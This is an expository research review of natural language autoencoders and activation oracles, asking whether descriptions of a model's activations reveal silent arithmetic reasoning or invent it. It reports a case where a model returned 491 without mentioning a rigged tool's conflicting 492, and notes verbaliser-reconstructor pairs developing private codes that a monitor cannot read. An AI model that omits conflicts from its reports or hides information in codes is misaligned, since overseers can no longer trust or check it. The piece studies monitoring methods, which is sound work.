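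The loss does not require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first show Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and ask what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and later penalise it for drifting too far from their style. Opus never sees the activations, so the verbaliser initially learns to reproduce guesses based on the text alone.

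### Why good reconstruction is evidence

The reconstructor never receives the activation, so anything it recovers about a particular vector must come from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French to check that the information was in the plain meaning of the words. The scores fell only slightly, but they would have fallen much further if the information had been in a code hidden in the exact wording.

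Editing a description can also change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line included "rabbit". The experimenters changed the rabbit to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions of the description into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. When they added it with enough strength, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the usual rhymes, although the steering worked only about half the time.

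In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and gone back to that result. An attribution graph, which doesn't depend on the NLA, supported this account by showing that features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem. The descriptions therefore reflected a result that the model had computed silently, though it was the final answer rather than an intermediate step.

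### Why it is not proof

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to recover an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They contrast this with the Dallas experiment, where a correct explanation meant that swapping Texas for California would produce "Sacramento", so any other output would have shown that the explanation was wrong.

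Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used one released NLA's own reconstructor to test which of several descriptions best fitted an activation. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description that differed in one false claim, the true description scored higher only 60.2 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. That result comes from just 35 comparisons, so it is compatible with no ability to tell the two apart. The second comparison is the relevant one for silent arithmetic, because a description with 36 and one with 38 differ in a single claim.

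The reconstructor may ignore most details. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims in an NLA's descriptions, one at a time, and only about 2 percent of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, since the test often misses them. In small artificial settings where Dingeto knew the exact content of every activation, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard runs, relying on false wording that a separately trained reconstructor could not use.

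Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model checked each claim against the text that the target model had read. Another had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates, using only the description:

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | True continuation picked |
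|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The descriptions are thus informative overall, but their details are unreliable. The middle column may overstate the problem for silent reasoning, because a correct claim about the model's plans would count as unsupported if the text didn't imply it. Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three open models and found that false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

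The loss also fails to reward some informative descriptions. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows this down to "east or west" is informative, but the average of those two directions is zero, just like the average of all four. For vectors of length 1, the smallest achievable loss is 2 − 2|μ|, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Here it is 2 with or without the description, so training doesn't reward the verbaliser for narrowing down the direction. Flow-NLA, an alternative from Lek and colleagues, has the reconstructor remove noise from a blurred copy of the activation. If the blurred copy points somewhere between north and east, adding the description "east or west" identifies the direction as east. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in false claims, but did not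 eliminate them.

### Asking questions of an activation

An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers a specific question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert one or more activations into a prompt next to a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?". They train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. In these examples, the oracle answers questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, classifies a text, or predicts the words before or after the activations.

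They then tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, the model gave hints about a word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, before anyone added the secret, so it can't have learned the word from the training that added it. This is good evidence that oracles can read something absent from the prompt. As with planted goals, though, the secret stays the same across prompts, so it is probably easier to find than an intermediate value.

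Oracles are convenient when a researcher knows what to ask. But asking "What is the second intermediate value?" implies to the oracle that there is one and encourages it to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10 percentage points, and that the oracles also gave confident false answers. An NLA gets no such hint, but its output may not include the value the researcher is looking for.

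### Nine hundred competition problems

A 2026 evaluation tested whether NLAs could reveal the steps of a silent solution. The evaluators used about 600 problems from American middle-school contests and 300 from Hungarian high-school contests. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B ten worked examples, stated each problem five times and required an immediate answer. Then they ran the NLAs released for these models on the activation at the last position before the answer.

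Five runs of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description, and the evaluators took the middle grade. The main categories were:

- **Method:** how the model tried to solve the problem.
- **Values:** which intermediate results it computed.
- **Coherence:** whether the description contains reasoning that leads to the model's answer.
- **Mistake:** whether it identifies an error that explains a wrong answer.

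Grades ran from "absent" and "spurious" through "ambiguous", where a reader has to interpret hints, to "lax", where one candidate stands out from some noise, and "strict", where there is no real doubt. Four of Gemma's problems show how the categories can diverge:

| Problem | Relevant content of the description | Method | Values | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonals of an octagon (20) | n(n − 3)/2 and 20 | Lax | Absent | Lax |
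| Three bottles each for 12 boys and 3 leaders (45) | 15 and 45 | Ambiguous | Lax | Ambiguous |
| Smallest solution of x⁴ − 34x² + 225 = 0 (−5) | All four solutions | Absent | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Largest of three two-digit primes that add up to 53 (23, but Gemma answered 43) | 13 and 17, among other numbers | Absent | Ambiguous | Absent |

The graders agreed closely on whether the model's answer appeared in a description, but much less on values and mistakes, so small differences in those two categories mean little.

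Gemma solved only 15 percent of all the problems and Llama 18 percent. The evaluators therefore concentrated on the 123 easiest, of which each model solved 45:

| Share of descriptions | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer appears | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Model's answer stands out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning towards it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
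| Resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The descriptions for Qwen2.5 were nearly useless. For wrong answers in this group, 6 percent of Gemma's descriptions and 3 percent of Llama's hinted at a mistake, but none gave reasonable confidence that the mistake explained the answer.

One of the best descriptions came from a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), which is (9 + 5) ÷ (6 + 1) = 14/7 = 2. Gemma's description included the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with a stray 1.5 and a few other distractions. This is the kind of reading a tester hopes for, because 14/7 is an intermediate value that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

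Problem 549 asks for the smallest positive n for which 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ + 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, which gives 63 and 65, but Gemma answered 561. The description seemed to reveal the mistake. It referred to pseudoprimes and Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest Carmichael number. The evaluators rewrote the description to be about powers of two with composite neighbours and steered Gemma with the difference between the two reconstructions, after which Gemma answered 6.

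Their comparisons weakened this result considerably. Steering vectors made from other problems' descriptions also corrected problem 549 about 17 percent of the time. Across 65 problems that looked promising for this kind of correction, a problem's own vector fixed 11 and a vector from a random other problem fixed 10. Pushing the activation in almost any direction may sometimes change a wrong answer. Opus 4.7 also easily guessed the Carmichael mistake from the problem and the number 561, without the description.

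The evaluators also compared each NLA's reconstructions with a constant, the model's average activation over the problems. For Qwen, the constant was closer to the actual activations. In a second test, they took one problem about buying soup with a dollar and varied only the price of a can. This time the constant was closer than the reconstructions from all three NLAs, although Gemma's reconstructions still reflected some of the differences between prices. The difference between a model reaching 36 and reaching 38 is probably about as small as the differences in this test, so a typical reconstruction error would be larger than the difference a tester wants to read.

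### How a verbaliser could invent the steps

Suppose an activation contains the running example, ((7 + 5) × 3 − 6) ÷ 2, and its answer, 15, but none of the intermediate values. A verbaliser that recovers the problem and the answer can do the arithmetic itself and write "12, 36, 30". This description would match the correct intermediate values and might also help the reconstructor, because it narrows down which problem the model was solving.

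The objection can be put in terms of probabilities. Let q be the question, a the model's answer, s the steps the model took, and D the steps in the description. The verbaliser is inventing if

P(D | q, a, s) = P(D | q, a),

which means that once the question and answer are fixed, the model's actual steps make no difference to the description. It is reading, at least in part, if D changes when only s changes. Ordinary test problems can't distinguish these cases, because most correct answers come with one obvious solution and nobody varies s separately.

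The evaluators also tried an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B, and the results provide some evidence that it made up solutions. When it received the activations over the text of the problem, it wrote fluent solutions that led to the right answer, and did so about as often when Qwen3 had got the problem badly wrong. In a more restricted version without those activations, it sometimes solved a different problem. For a problem about dividing 128 students into teams of at most eight, which Qwen3 had correctly answered with 16, it described dividing 32 people into groups of eight and got 4.

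The reconstruction score isn't a reliable way to tell whether a description was invented. The evaluators had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make up descriptions from the problem statements alone. A single made-up description usually scored worse than the real NLA's, but the best of ten scored as well.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found the same weakness on factual questions. On six common tests, such as naming a country's currency, a Llama model that received only the text averaged 64 percent, as did a trained verbaliser that read Llama's activations. They then created cases where the verbaliser had learned facts that the target model hadn't, and it often answered from its own knowledge.

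### Replies to the objection

NLAs often garble the question, which makes it less likely that they are solving the problem themselves. In the soup problem, cans cost 24 cents, but Gemma's description had a dollar divided by 25 cents. If a verbaliser can't recover the numbers in the question, any correct intermediate values it gives may come from the activation rather than from its own calculation. However, it might recover more of the question than it writes down, since its space is limited and it doesn't need to include everything.

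On the full set of problems, the evaluators looked only at those of Gemma's descriptions in which the model's answer stood out. The reasoning was reasonably coherent in 27 percent of these when the answer was right, and in one in 26 when it was wrong. This counts against the idea that the verbaliser needs only the answer to produce good steps. The verbaliser could still be inventing the steps, because steps towards a correct answer are easier to make up than steps towards a wrong one.

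Commenters on the evaluation questioned the comparison with a constant. If Qwen's reconstructions were all off in the same direction, the NLA could score badly overall and still track differences between problems. One of the evaluators subtracted this shared error, and more than three-quarters of Qwen's reconstructions then beat the constant. This shows that the NLA distinguishes between problems, but it doesn't change the soup-price result, where Qwen's NLA barely responded to the changed number. The commenter who had suggested the correction called the improvement modest and still thought current open NLAs were not very useful.

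The models may also have done little silent reasoning for an NLA to describe. At the layer that Gemma's NLA reads, a probe predicted the first token of the answer no better than always guessing "1" would, though the evaluators had little data to train it on. At the last layer, a probe was right about 80 percent of the time. An NLA that reads several layers and positions might find steps that a single activation doesn't contain.

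Stronger verbalisers could do better too. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 beat those for two smaller Claude models on four of five tests of what its descriptions reveal, although its reconstructions were less accurate. The target models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verbaliser quality. A stronger verbaliser would also be better at solving the problem on its own, so higher scores on ordinary problems would not answer the objection.

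### An experiment that separates reading from inventing

To settle the matter, a tester needs two models that give the same answer to the same question by different steps. Planted errors can provide them. Suppose a tester trains one copy of a model so that every product comes out 2 too high, and another so that every difference does. On the running example, both copies answer 16:

| Model | After adding | After multiplying | After subtracting | Answer |
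|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products 2 too high | 12 | 38 | 32 | 16 |
| Differences 2 too high | 12 | 36 | 32 | 16 |

The two copies give identical answers to every problem of this form, so a verbaliser can't distinguish them using only the question and the answer, 16. "38" should appear much more often for the first copy if the verbaliser's output is based on the steps in the activations, but equally often for both if the steps are made up.

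Both errors lead to the same final answer, so the tester would have to plant them through separate exercises in multiplication and subtraction. Each copy might learn its error but not use it in longer problems, or might skip the steps and add 1 to the usual answer. The tester would have to use activation patching to confirm that the first copy computes 38 and uses it. The same design works without errors if one copy computes 36 and then 30, while the other computes 12 × 1.5 − 3, with 18 as the intermediate result.

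The verbaliser should start as a copy of the original model, made before anyone plants the errors. In one test in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated investigator tried to uncover a motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and less than 3 percent without one. But this NLA started as a copy of the trained model, so some of the information it gave about the motive may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations.

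To test causation, a tester could then change "38" to "40" in the description and steer the first copy with the difference between the two reconstructions. If the later steps use that value, the answer should become (40 − 6) ÷ 2 = 17. Edits borrowed from other problems should rarely produce 17, so this test would avoid the ambiguity of problem 549.

Two papers have already used parts of this design. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes models that each have a different planted word, and counts how often the descriptions of one model contain another model's word. These false positives were rare except for generic words such as "book" and "song". *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) tested a reader on the latent tokens of small CODI models, mixing true intermediate values with values from other problems. The reader's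 typical error was to give a high probability to numbers that appeared in the question.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) splits the work between two models. The first turns the activation back into the original text, and the second answers questions using only that text. People can check the text for errors, but if someone asked for an intermediate value that the text didn't contain, the second model would have to calculate it.

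Of the later tests of NLAs, those by Lek and colleagues use the largest open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, but they check claims against the source text, not against steps the model computed silently. Denamganaï also does not test claims about a model's own processing. Models as capable as GPT-6 Astra would provide a much better test because they can solve far more of the competition problems silently, but this would require access to their activations and a verbaliser trained to read them.
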